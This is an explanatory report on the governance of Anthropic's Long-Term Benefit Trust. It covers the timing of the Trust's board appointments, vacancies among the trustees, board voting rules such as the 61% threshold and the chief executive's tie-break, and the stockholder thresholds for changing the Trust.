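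Investors could have more influence through money and computing power than through advice. Training a large AI model requires vast numbers of specialised chips, which Anthropic rented largely from its two biggest investors. Amazon was its primary cloud provider, and both companies also sold access to Anthropic's models to their own customers. A supplier that can cut off the chips or refuse the next loan can influence the company without a board seat.

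The CMA examined this possibility for Google. It concluded that Anthropic had avoided depending on one company by buying computing from both Amazon and Google, selling its models through several channels and continuing to raise money from other investors. None of the agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting. The regulator also read many internal documents and found that contact between the two companies was mostly technical. In November 2024 it decided that Google did not have "material influence", the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises.

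That is good evidence about Google in 2024, because the CMA could demand documents that outsiders never see. It does not settle whether Amazon, the larger supplier, had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA dropped that case without deciding the question, because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was below the 25% the law requires. Amazon maintained throughout that it had no such influence.

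The regulator also examined only whether an investor could shape Anthropic's behaviour in the market, which is a narrower question than who controlled the company. It had no reason to study how the directors would weigh the risks of a dangerous model against the next funding round. Directors know that Anthropic gets chips from Amazon even if Amazon never contacts them, and that knowledge would affect a Trust-elected director as much as one elected by investors.

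Anthropic also bought more computing after the two decisions. In 2026 capefearadvisors described a financing vehicle that had bought Google's chips and leased them back to Anthropic, with about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom. Such arrangements spread the financing over more companies, but Anthropic still needed Google's chips.

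## When the Trust filled its seats

From November 2024 the Trust had the right to elect three of Anthropic's five directors, but at that point it had elected only one. Trust-elected directors did not become a majority of the board until 14 April 2026, about 17 months later. The majority lasted 38 days, until one of those directors resigned.

In December 2023 the Trust had the right to fill one of Anthropic's five board seats, but the trustees had not yet elected anyone and the seat was empty. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that month that the Trust "elects a subset of the board (presently one of five seats)". This correctly described the Trust's right, but it could be misread as saying that a director elected by the Trust was already in office.

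### Seats available and seats filled

The third column below gives the seats the Trust could fill. The fourth gives the directors it had elected, out of all those serving at the time.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust-elected directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic creates the Class T stock | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins, Luke Muehlhauser leaves | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
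| July 2024 | Right to a second seat begins | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | Right to a third seat begins | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 28 May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | Probably 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic has not confirmed that the Trust elected Liddell, but the evidence favours it.

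The Trust took about a year to fill its first seat, ten or eleven months to fill its second and about 15 months to fill its third. The fourth seat came when the board grew, and the Trust filled it 60 days after the third. The 17-month gap before the Trust had elected a majority of the board could be two weeks longer or shorter, because the exact day in November 2024 is unknown.

The Trust was furthest behind between November 2024 and May 2025, when it had the right to three seats but only one director in office.

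### Jay Kreps and Luke Muehlhauser's seat

Kreps co-founded and ran Confluent, a data infrastructure company. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* states that the Trust appointed him. He must have taken the Trust's first seat, because it could not fill a second for another two months. The plan had been to elect this director in September 2023, so he joined about eight months late.

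Anthropic said in the same announcement that Muehlhauser was "separately" stepping down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Because Kreps joined as Muehlhauser left, the board still had four members. A commenter under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that Kreps had replaced Muehlhauser and that Anthropic had not added the fifth director it had promised.

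The commenter was right about the number of directors but wrong about the seat. Muehlhauser's seat belonged to the Series A investors until July 2024, so the Trust had no right to fill it in May. Kreps took a different seat, which had been empty for a year, and Muehlhauser's became vacant. The investors could apparently have named a successor for the remaining weeks, but the Trust's candidate would soon have replaced that person. Another comment in the thread gave this as the likely reason they didn't name one.

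From July the empty seat was the Trust's responsibility. It stayed empty until Hastings joined the following May.

Some forum readers found the timing of Kreps's appointment suspicious, because Anthropic announced it within days of the post that questioned the Trust's power. One saw about a 75% chance that the company was trying to limit bad publicity after missing its schedule, but guessed that the appointment had been "in the works for a while". Another thought it was a coincidence or a response to pressure inside the company. Anthropic could hardly have found and vetted a director in a few days, so the post affected at most the timing of the announcement.

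### Reed Hastings and a full board

Investing.com's *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic's board of directors* (2025) dates the second appointment to 28 May 2025. Hastings had run Netflix for more than 25 years and had served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Anthropic again said the Trust had chosen the director. Shah, the Trust's chair, cited Hastings' leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity.

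After Hastings joined, the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings held Anthropic's five board seats. The Trust was entitled to one more seat, but a founder still held it, so a third appointment probably had to wait until the board grew.

### Whether the Trust chose Chris Liddell

The board had expanded by 13 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell as its sixth director. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy chief of staff in the White House during Donald Trump's first term. This time Anthropic did not credit the Trust with the appointment. It wrote only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board, which is true of the board as a whole but does not specify who elected Liddell.

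The omission became important two months later, when Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board". A majority of the seven-member board is four, but R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had publicly attributed only three directors to the Trust: Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan.

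Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who returned to the old forum thread in 2026, first thought the fourth was Liddell. Stein-Perlman suggested Daniela Amodei instead. He believed that her seat had passed from the common stockholders to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had never replaced her, so Anthropic might now be counting her as one of the Trust's directors. He said he did not recall a clean source for this. Kingston found this more likely than his own idea and edited his comment.

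Kingston's first answer was probably right. If Anthropic had counted Daniela Amodei as a Trust appointee, Trust-appointed directors would have held three of the five seats when Hastings joined in May 2025. They would have lost that majority when Liddell joined, leaving them with three of six, and regained it when Narasimhan joined 11 months after Hastings. Nothing in the April announcement suggests this happened. If Liddell was the Trust's choice, the count went from two of five to three of six to four of seven, and Narasimhan's arrival created the first majority.

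loops also attributes Liddell to the Trust, by elimination, since the Amodeis and Razavi account for the three seats that other stockholders fill. This argument is only as good as its assumption that both Amodeis sat in common seats. That is the natural reading, but if Daniela Amodei had stayed in a Trust seat, Liddell could have held the second common seat.

A remark from January 2026 offers a little more support. When two founding trustees left, Shah praised their part in "appointing board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings" (Anthropic, 2026). He didn't mention Daniela Amodei, although "like" means he wasn't necessarily giving a full list.

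If Stein-Perlman was right, the trustees had picked only three of the seven directors as of April 2026, and Anthropic reached its majority by counting its own president as the fourth.

### Kreps's departure and the open seat

Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, after two years on the board. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest, but offers no evidence. His departure left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders.

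The Trust had still not filled his seat, its fourth, when loops wrote on 7 October, four and a half months later. No successor appears in the coverage of the stock market filing Anthropic published later that month. The Trust's three remaining directors held important positions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* listed Hastings as the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee.

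The vacancy did not make the prospectus inaccurate because, according to NDTV Profit's description, the Class T directors make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. Four of the seven seats belonged to the Trust, whether or not they were filled.

### Was the promise kept?

Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (September 2023) that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In 2026, Kingston asked whether the Trust had done so and answered "Kinda". He accepted the April announcement but noted that Kreps had left soon afterwards and said he had seen no timetable for a replacement.

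Whether "kinda" is fair depends on what Anthropic had promised. If it promised the Trust the right to elect a majority of the board, it kept that promise in November 2024. If it promised that the Trust would actually elect a majority, it kept that promise in April 2026, assuming the Trust chose Liddell. The later date was still 13 months before the charter's deadline of 24 May 2027.

Anthropic did not promise that every seat would stay full, and it could not have stopped a director from resigning, so the better answer to Kingston's question is yes. But he is right to be cautious about the board after 22 May 2026, because the Trust no longer had a majority of the voting directors.

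Kingston also found it strange that Anthropic still linked to the 2023 text, which describes the majority as a future step. Reporters repeated the old wording. In July 2026, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the Trust's authority as still expanding towards a majority. In October, almost two years after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the Trust could elect a growing share of the board and "eventually a majority".

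### Vacancies among the trustees

The body that had to find directors was itself short of members for most of this time.

| Date | Change | Trustees serving |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic introduces Matheny, Bahl, Shah, Christiano and Robinson | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins, Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
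| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Trust did not gain a new member until more than a year after Christiano left, and it had not returned to five trustees by late October 2026.

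The new trustees had different backgrounds from the first two to leave. Anthropic presented Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, as a source of national security expertise. Cuéllar had been a justice of California's supreme court and led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and Anthropic expected him to contribute to its economic research. Stubbs is an astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

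In 2024 Stein-Perlman worried that the Trust was losing its AI safety experts and choosing directors from outside the field. Two years later, when only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke were left as trustees, Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of AI less well. He also wondered whether investors had voted to shrink the Trust. Apparently they had not, since Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, had reported in July that Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee, and Kahn described two open places before Stubbs took one of them.

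Cuéllar's departure is the most awkward of the five. He left after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are paid only for their time and service, but they can evidently take jobs at the company afterwards. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But he was serving when Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board, so he presumably had a say in at least one of those appointments.

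The dates give little support to the idea that a shortage of trustees slowed the appointments. The Trust had three trustees each time one of its four directors joined the board. It elected nobody in the last months of 2023, when it had all five trustees. With three trustees, it took a year to follow Kreps with Hastings, but in early 2026 it added two directors in 60 days.

The number of trustees could still have contributed to the delay. A search for a director begins long before the appointment, and the remaining trustees had to search while working full-time running other organisations and finding their own successors. But none of them has publicly blamed the delay on this.

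### Other reasons for the delay

Neither Anthropic nor the trustees have explained the 17 months, so the reasons have to come from the sequence of events.

A lack of free seats is the best-supported explanation for much of the nine-month gap between Hastings and Liddell. Hastings's arrival left the five-member board full, and once the board grew, the Trust filled two seats in quick succession. However, the date of the enlargement is unknown, and the new seats may have stood empty for a while.

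It can't explain the six months before Hastings, when Muehlhauser's old seat was vacant and the Trust could have filled it at any time. A slow search is a more plausible explanation for that period. Anthropic's board had taken a year to find the first trustees, and a director needed similar qualities plus experience running a large organisation. But the trustees had long notice, because the board's determination in March 2024 fixed the date of the third seat. The third Trust-elected director arrived 23 months after that determination.

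Conflicts of interest probably made the search harder. People who know AI well tend to work for its developers, invest in them, advise governments about them or run companies that buy from them. Matheny left the Trust over a potential conflict, and loops suspects that Kreps resigned because of one. Neither case shows that a conflict ruled out a candidate for the board.

The trustees may also have been in no hurry because they agreed with Anthropic's reasons for a slow schedule. Anthropic had argued in 2023 that a young company often functions best with streamlined governance and few stakeholders, and that a gradual phase-in would leave time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. These arguments did not justify falling behind the schedule, however.

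Anthropic or its investors may also have held the trustees back. The trustees had to consult the company's leaders about new trustees, they relied on the company for information, and the unpublished Voting Agreement might limit whom they could elect to the board. No trustee has complained of interference, and no rejected candidate has come forward. The only change known to have affected the pace is the enlargement of the board, which allowed the Trust to reach its majority without removing a founder.

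## What a majority of seats could decide

A board normally decides by simple majority, so three Trust-elected directors on a five-seat board could outvote the other two on most questions. Under the charter in force in March 2025, however, some matters could need the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the directors, and the chief executive had a second vote to break ties.

### Simple majorities

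Under Delaware's default rules, a board can approve a proposal at a meeting only if directors holding more than half of the board's seats attend and more than half of those attending vote for it. On a seven-seat board, at least four directors must attend, even when one seat is empty. Four Trust-elected directors could therefore meet and decide without the others, but three could do so only if Anthropic's bylaws set a lower attendance requirement. Directors can also approve a proposal in writing without meeting, but only if all of them sign.

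With enough votes, Trust-elected directors could replace the chief executive, set executives' pay or reject a takeover. Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for testing and safeguarding its models, need the board's approval, so these directors could also block them. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, NDTV Profit reported. A simple majority of directors could make that choice.

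Mergers and charter amendments also need stockholder approval, though directors can block them by themselves. According to loops, a simple majority of the board can issue stock that Anthropic's charter already authorises. Creating a new series of preferred stock requires a charter amendment, and so a stockholder vote, unless the charter lets the board set the terms of new series itself. NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter from the trade body for American venture investors, calls this arrangement "blank check preferred". Changing the Trust's own rights requires the approval of 75% of the board, among other approvals.

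### The 61% rule

The March 2025 charter gives each director one vote, with an exception for matters listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement. On those matters, as long as voting preferred holders can elect a director, the board may need either an ordinary majority that includes that director or the votes of at least 61% of the directors then serving. That director was Yasmin Razavi.

| Directors serving | Votes in favour | Share | Enough without Razavi's vote? |
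|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | No |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 66.7% | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | 57.1% | No |
| 7 | 5 | 71.4% | Yes |

Three Trust-elected directors would have made up 60% of a full five-seat board, one percentage point short of the 61% threshold. The rule therefore in effect required four votes out of five, the same number as an 80% threshold. A 60% threshold would have let the three act alone. On a seven-seat board, 61% is 4.27 votes, so the Trust's four directors would have needed a fifth vote.

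The percentage is based on directors in office, so an empty seat could change the result. If one of the three directors elected by other stockholders had left a full seven-seat board, the Trust's four would have been two-thirds of the remaining six and could have met the requirement on their own. If one of the Trust's directors had left instead, its other three would have been only half of the remaining six.

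The side Razavi voted with needed fewer votes to prevail. If the rule still applied after Reed Hastings joined the board in May 2025, she and the two Amodeis could have approved a listed matter over the objections of Hastings and Jay Kreps, but no three directors could have done so without her.

Under the rule, a Trust-elected majority could still have voted down a listed proposal. It would have needed the extra vote only to make the board do something the other directors opposed, such as dismissing the chief executive.

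### Whether the rule covered the chief executive

The charter does not repeat the list of matters, and Anthropic has not published the Investors' Rights Agreement. The phrase "may be required" also means that the agreement determines when the special approval applies, so the charter alone does not show that the rule covered any particular decision.

In venture-backed companies, such lists commonly include taking on large debts, making deals with insiders, changing the main business, and hiring and dismissing senior executives. Anthropic's list could easily have included dismissing the chief executive, but there is no direct evidence either way.

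If it did, Razavi would have had something close to a veto. If the Trust had filled all three of its seats on the five-seat board, the other two directors would have been Razavi and Dario Amodei, so the fourth vote to dismiss Amodei could have come only from Razavi or Amodei himself. On the seven-seat board, the fifth vote would have had to come from Razavi, Amodei or Amodei's sister.

The problem never arose on the five-seat board, where the Trust had at most two directors. Anthropic may have dropped the rule before the Trust briefly held a majority in 2026.

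Approval rights for an investor's director are ordinary in venture finance, and Anthropic's version was weaker than many. A common form of the clause requires the investors' director to agree, but at Anthropic the other directors could proceed without Razavi if enough of them agreed. It would have been unusual for investors who had put in hundreds of millions of dollars to ask for less.

### The chief executive's second vote

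If a board vote is tied and the chief executive is a director, the charter gives him another vote to break the tie, unless he has a conflict of interest or is otherwise not disinterested.

When Anthropic adopted the March 2025 charter, Dario Amodei's second vote mattered more than the Trust's unfilled majority. Only four directors were in office: the two Amodeis, Razavi and Kreps. If the Amodeis agreed on an ordinary proposal and neither had a conflict, his second vote would have carried it by three to two even if the other two directors opposed it.

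The Amodeis could not do the same on a matter covered by the 61% rule. The charter treats a proportion of the directors as a proportion of their votes, and the Amodeis' three votes out of five, counting the second vote, came to 60%. They would still have needed Razavi or Kreps. In the spring of 2025 the rule therefore limited the founders in practice, but there was not yet a Trust-elected majority for it to affect.

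Ties became possible again in 2026, when the board twice had three Trust-elected directors and three others, assuming that the Trust chose Chris Liddell.

Suppose management proposes a large computing contract after Kreps's resignation in May. The Amodeis and Razavi vote for it, and Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan vote against. Dario Amodei breaks the tie with a second vote, and the contract passes four to three. If the Trust had filled its fourth seat and the new director had also voted against the contract, the board would have rejected it four to three.

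Now suppose the three Trust-elected directors propose delaying a new model and the other three oppose it. The second vote makes no difference here, because a tied proposal fails. With one seat empty, the Trust-elected directors therefore could not pass a proposal by themselves. They also could not stop one that the other three supported, since the tie-break would let the chief executive's side pass it.

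Dario Amodei would have no second vote to break a tie on a proposal to dismiss him, because he would have a personal interest in the outcome. If the three Trust-elected directors voted to dismiss him and the other three voted against, the proposal would fail and he would remain chief executive.

The charter removes only the second vote in such a case. If Amodei stayed out of the meeting, the Trust-elected directors would win by three to two, and the remaining five directors would be enough for a valid meeting under the default rules. If he attended but abstained, their three votes would fall short of a majority of the six directors present. Directors often step aside when a board votes on their own position, but this clause does not require it.

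A tie can also work against a chief executive with a conflict of interest. If the board split three to three on raising his pay, he could not use a second vote to approve the raise.

### Changes between charter versions

| Charter version | 61% rule | Chief executive's second vote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Absent | Probably present |
| March 2025 | Present | Present |
| May 2026 | Not established | Almost certainly present |
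| September 2026 | Reported absent | Present |

Anthropic added the 61% rule between 21 September 2023, when the charter lacked it, and March 2025, when the charter included it. Zach Stein-Perlman's collection of charters could narrow this down, since Willison says it includes versions up to 2024. Stein-Perlman had not compared them closely and did not notice the new clause until another reader pointed it out. The second vote is probably older, because that reader described only the 61% clause as a worrying addition.

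Anthropic has not said why it added the rule. The timing looks unfavourable to the Trust, because its right to three of five seats began within those 18 months and 61% is the lowest whole percentage that three directors could not reach. But the 61% threshold also stopped the Amodeis from using the second vote on a four-member board, and investors had reason to guard against both groups. The rule may also have reinforced a right that investors already had by contract, since Delaware requires a company to put special voting powers for individual directors in its charter.

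The date of the rule's removal is about as uncertain. In October 2026 loops reported that the charter as amended in September did not contain the rule, unlike "previous versions", but did not identify the last version that did. Anthropic therefore removed it between March 2025 and September 2026. An earlier amendment is somewhat more likely than the September one, because loops did not find the September changes very interesting. If Anthropic dropped the rule when it enlarged the board to seven seats, the Trust's four directors never had to reach 61%.

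Razavi kept some influence under the September 2026 charter. If she does not approve certain share issues, such as a new employee option plan, anti-dilution provisions apply. Such provisions usually let preferred holders convert their stock into more common shares after the company sells new shares at a low price. The board could go ahead without her approval, but the extra shares from conversion might then dilute the common holders.

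She may have had other powers too, and loops thinks the Investors' Rights Agreement probably still gives her some. A company can promise its investors by contract not to take certain steps without their consent, so the investors may have kept some of the rule's protections even though the rule is not in the charter.

### Where the missing vote could come from

The Trust could end the risk of a three-to-three split by filling its vacant seat, as loops urged. With seven directors present and voting, there could be no tie, so the second vote would not matter.

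Replacing a director who repeatedly votes against the Trust's wishes could give the Trust four votes instead of three on the seven-seat board. It could not provide the fifth vote that the 61% rule would have required, because the Trust has no say over the other three seats. Removal is also risky without a successor ready. If the Trust dismissed one of its four directors and took a year to find another, as it did when filling its first seat, it would create the same tie that followed Kreps's resignation.

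All these calculations assume that directors vote as the people who elected them would want, but their legal duties do not require this. Razavi might vote to delay a dangerous model because a disaster would also ruin the investors who elected her, and a Trust-elected director might conclude that management was right. No account of a three-to-three vote at Anthropic has become public. Under the 61% rule, a Trust-elected majority would have had to persuade one more director, and might well have done so if it had good evidence of serious danger.

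## How stockholders could change or end the arrangement

Under the rules in force before the stock market listing, a large enough vote of Anthropic's stockholders could alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The charter set a lower threshold for that vote until November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, and a higher one afterwards. Changing the Trust's rights in the charter also required the approval of 75% of the board. Readers of the charter disagree about whether these votes would have been enough. The Trust Agreement probably contains the answer, but it was still unpublished in early October 2026.

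### The failsafe

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it, which is possible only until the Trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees.

Until November 2024, the trustees and directors could change the arrangement by agreement. The lawyers don't explain why this option ended, but from then on the trustees could in principle elect most of the directors. If the option had remained, the trustees could have expanded their own powers with the consent of those directors and without asking the stockholders.

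Anthropic calls the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe". The lawyers present it as protection for stockholders against the trustees and as a source of flexibility in an untried structure. The trustees choose their own successors, so without the failsafe the stockholders could not have replaced trustees who followed the Trust's rules but ran the company badly through its board.

Anthropic also said that the required supermajorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in. According to Morley and colleagues, this was because experience would accumulate, presumably leaving fewer design mistakes to correct, and because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology grew more powerful.

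The Trust was therefore easiest to alter early on, when it had the fewest board seats and so the fewest directors to argue against a change. Investors who regretted agreeing to the Trust had their best chance of undoing it then.

### The two levels in the charter

The charter calls the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold". AI Lab Watch published the clause in full in June 2024. At each level, stockholders could meet the threshold with either three separate approvals or one vote of all the voting stock.

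| Whose approval | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Or, in place of all three, the whole voting stock | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The vote of the whole stock excludes the Class T shares, so the trustees could not vote against a change to their own powers. Both methods also exclude non-voting preferred stock, the kind Amazon and Google held.

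Under the charter, the stockholder vote required to change the Trust's powers rose only once, a year after the last step of the phase-in. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the Trust therefore had the right to elect a majority of the board, but stockholders could still change its powers by the easier vote.

Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic's description of growing supermajorities was "odd and misleading" if it referred to this clause, though he allowed that it might refer to the Trust Agreement instead. His criticism is fair for the early years, when the clause required three simple majorities, not supermajorities. The requirement for Series A stock later fell slightly, from more than half to exactly half, but the approvals needed from the founders and from other preferred holders rose substantially.

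### Who could block a change

Suppose Anthropic's voting stock carries 1,000 votes, of which the founders have 300, employees 100, the Series A investors 100 and the other holders of voting preferred stock 500. These numbers are invented because nobody outside the company has worked out the real ones.

At the lower level, the three separate approvals require 151 founder votes, 51 Series A votes and 251 votes from the other preferred holders. The total is 453 out of 1,000, so holders of less than half the voting stock could change the Trust's powers. At the higher level, the approvals require 225, 50 and 375 votes, for a total of 650. A vote of all the stock together requires 750 votes at the lower level and 850 at the higher level.

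To stop a change, a group has to be able to defeat both methods:

| Group voting against | Votes | Can it defeat the separate approvals? | Can it defeat the vote of the whole stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Employees | 100 | No | No |
| Series A investors | 100 | Yes | No |
| Other voting preferred holders | 500 | Yes | Yes |

The Series A investors can refuse their separate approval, but the other stockholders together have 900 votes, which is enough at either level. Employees have no separate approval to refuse. With these numbers, only the founders or the other preferred holders can protect the Trust alone.

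The Series A veto could have mattered because these investors were more likely than most venture funds to want the Trust to survive. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, and their first director came from Open Philanthropy. But the other holders could bypass the veto with 85% of the total vote, so its strength depended on the Series A investors' share of that vote.

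Anthropic's founders could probably block both methods. The seven co-founders had nearly equal stakes, so if all their shares carried votes, any four could have given the founders' approval at the lower level. The higher level would have required six, which means that from November 2025 any two founders, such as Dario and Daniela Amodei, could have blocked the separate approvals.

The founders needed more than 15% of the votes to defeat a vote of the whole stock at the higher level. Together they owned roughly 14% of the company, but some shares carried no votes. If non-voting shares made up more than about 7% of the company, the founders' 14% came to more than 15% of the votes. Amazon's and Google's holdings alone were probably larger than 7%. The margin is thin, though, and the founders' 14% includes some stock options, which carry no votes.

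New share sales could also shift voting power. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic's ability to create or transfer voting power might matter as much as the thresholds. In the example, the company would have to sell shares carrying another 1,000 votes before the founders' 300 fell to 15% and they could no longer block the vote of the whole stock. Anthropic's large funding rounds of September 2025 and May 2026 each sold only about 7% of the company, so halving the founders' share would have taken many rounds of that size.

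The listing brings different amendment rules, under which, according to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### Three-quarters of the board

Stockholders could not change the Trust's charter rights alone, even if they met the threshold. Amending the Class T provisions, or the charter's article on amendments, also required approval from at least 75% of the board.

On a full five-seat board with one Trust-elected director, the other four make up 80% of the board and can approve the amendment. Once the Trust has elected two directors, the remaining three make up only 60%, which is too few to approve it. The Trust therefore needed only two directors to gain the great deal of independence that Stein-Perlman expected the rule to give it with three.

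The board had an empty seat for its first two years under the Trust, so it matters whether the 75% is measured against authorised seats or serving directors. Stein-Perlman's summary says only "the board". The 61% rule in the March 2025 charter uses "then serving directors", but the amendment article may count differently. The table shows the other directors' share under each method.

| Period | Directors serving | Trust-elected | Others as a share of serving directors | Others as a share of authorised seats |
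|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| May 2024 to May 2025 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 60% |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 5 | 2 | 60% | 60% |
| February to April 2026 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 43% |
| April to May 2026 | 7 | 4 | 43% | 43% |
| From 22 May 2026 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 43% |

In the first year, the Trust had no protection on the board, whether the rule counted serving directors or authorised seats. In the second year, the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi made up exactly 75% of the serving directors, so they could have approved an amendment over Jay Kreps's objection if the rule counted serving directors. If it counted authorised seats, they fell short, and Kreps alone could have stopped them. The empty seat would then have protected the Trust as effectively as a second Trust-elected director.

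After Reed Hastings joined in May 2025, the other directors could no longer approve an amendment by themselves on either count. They needed one more vote, from Kreps or Hastings. On the full seven-seat board of April 2026, an amendment took six votes, so three of the Trust's four directors would have had to support it. (These 2026 figures assume that the Trust chose Chris Liddell.)

The trustees could also remove a director who was about to vote to weaken the Trust, if they learned of the plan in time. This power made the board requirement harder to meet than the number of votes alone would indicate.

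The Trust was most vulnerable before May 2024, when it had not yet elected a director and simple majorities of three groups of stock could meet the threshold for changing or ending the arrangement. Because appointments were slow, Trust-elected directors did not make up a majority until April 2026, five months after the higher threshold took effect, so stockholders never had the easier vote while the board had a Trust-elected majority.

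### Whether the charter allowed an override at all

Stein-Perlman pointed out an unresolved issue in his own account. He read Article IV(D) of the charter to mean that Class T stock exists forever unless the Trust agrees to convert it into ordinary common stock, and that under paragraph (5)(a) Anthropic cannot disempower the holder while the stock exists. If that reading was correct, the Trust could veto any amendment that took away its powers, even one that met the stockholder thresholds.

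He wrote that this reading "seems crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood the paragraph, and set it aside. He was still confused by it in a later comment under AI Lab Watch's forum copy. The amendment article gives special protection to the Class T provisions but not to Article VIII(B), which distributes the board seats. He first took this for a loophole, but then relied on the same confusing paragraph, (5)(a), to conclude that the loophole was probably closed.

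In October 2026, loops examined the charter as amended that September and reached much the same conclusion, but with more certainty. According to loops, no provision allows other stockholders to override the Trust. The charter allows Class T stock to be converted, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. The means of ending the Trust must therefore be in the Trust Agreement.

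The two accounts describe different versions of the charter, so Anthropic may have changed the text in between. But both readers found the same rule in the same numbered paragraph on stock conversion, which makes a major rewrite of that part unlikely.

Delaware law supports loops's conclusion. Section 242 of the state's corporation law gives the holders of a class of stock their own vote on a charter amendment that would adversely change the class's powers, even if the charter gives them no vote. The Trust holds all the Class T stock, so the trustees could have blocked an amendment that directly weakened that stock's rights. Delaware's courts have not extended this protection to mergers, which can replace a company's charter. A merger might have let stockholders bypass the trustees unless Anthropic's charter ruled it out.

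The thresholds still had a purpose on this reading. Requiring stockholder approval as well as the Trust's consent would stop the trustees from handing their power over the board to someone else, and the name "Transfer Approval Threshold" fits that purpose.

However, Morley and colleagues, who had drafted the documents, wrote that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees. Their statement and loops's reading can both be right if the failsafe works through the Trust Agreement. For example, stockholders might be able to amend that agreement to install new trustees, who would then control the Class T stock. Because the charter would not change, its 75% board requirement might not apply. Stein-Perlman saw this possibility in 2024 and limited his praise of the board requirement to charter amendments.

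Morley and colleagues describe a "single, harmonized set of processes" across all the main documents, so the charter's 75% and 85% voting thresholds probably also apply to amending the Trust Agreement.

### The secrecy of the Trust Agreement

A company has to file charter amendments with Delaware, where anyone can order a copy for a small fee, but the Trust doesn't have to file its agreement or any changes to it. Stockholders and Anthropic could have rewritten the Trust Agreement without the public finding out, so Stein-Perlman asked the company to promise to announce important changes promptly.

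He also asked Anthropic to publish the agreement or, as a compromise, to let someone he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement and publish any serious concerns. In October 2026, loops repeated the request for publication and extended it to the Voting Agreement, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable AI models.

Companies often have to publish important contracts when they list their shares, and loops thought both agreements might become public that way. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October. It is unclear whether the exhibits included the Trust Agreement.

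### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

In 2024, before the thresholds were public, Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that the Trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had said that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Without the percentages, the public could not tell how hard that would be, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to do it. Stockholders might never need to do so, because trustees might avoid provoking them for fear of losing their powers.

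Finally, he inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details would look bad, since the company could easily have stated a percentage instead of using the word "supermajority". He objected mainly to the secrecy. He didn't claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that someone might need to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

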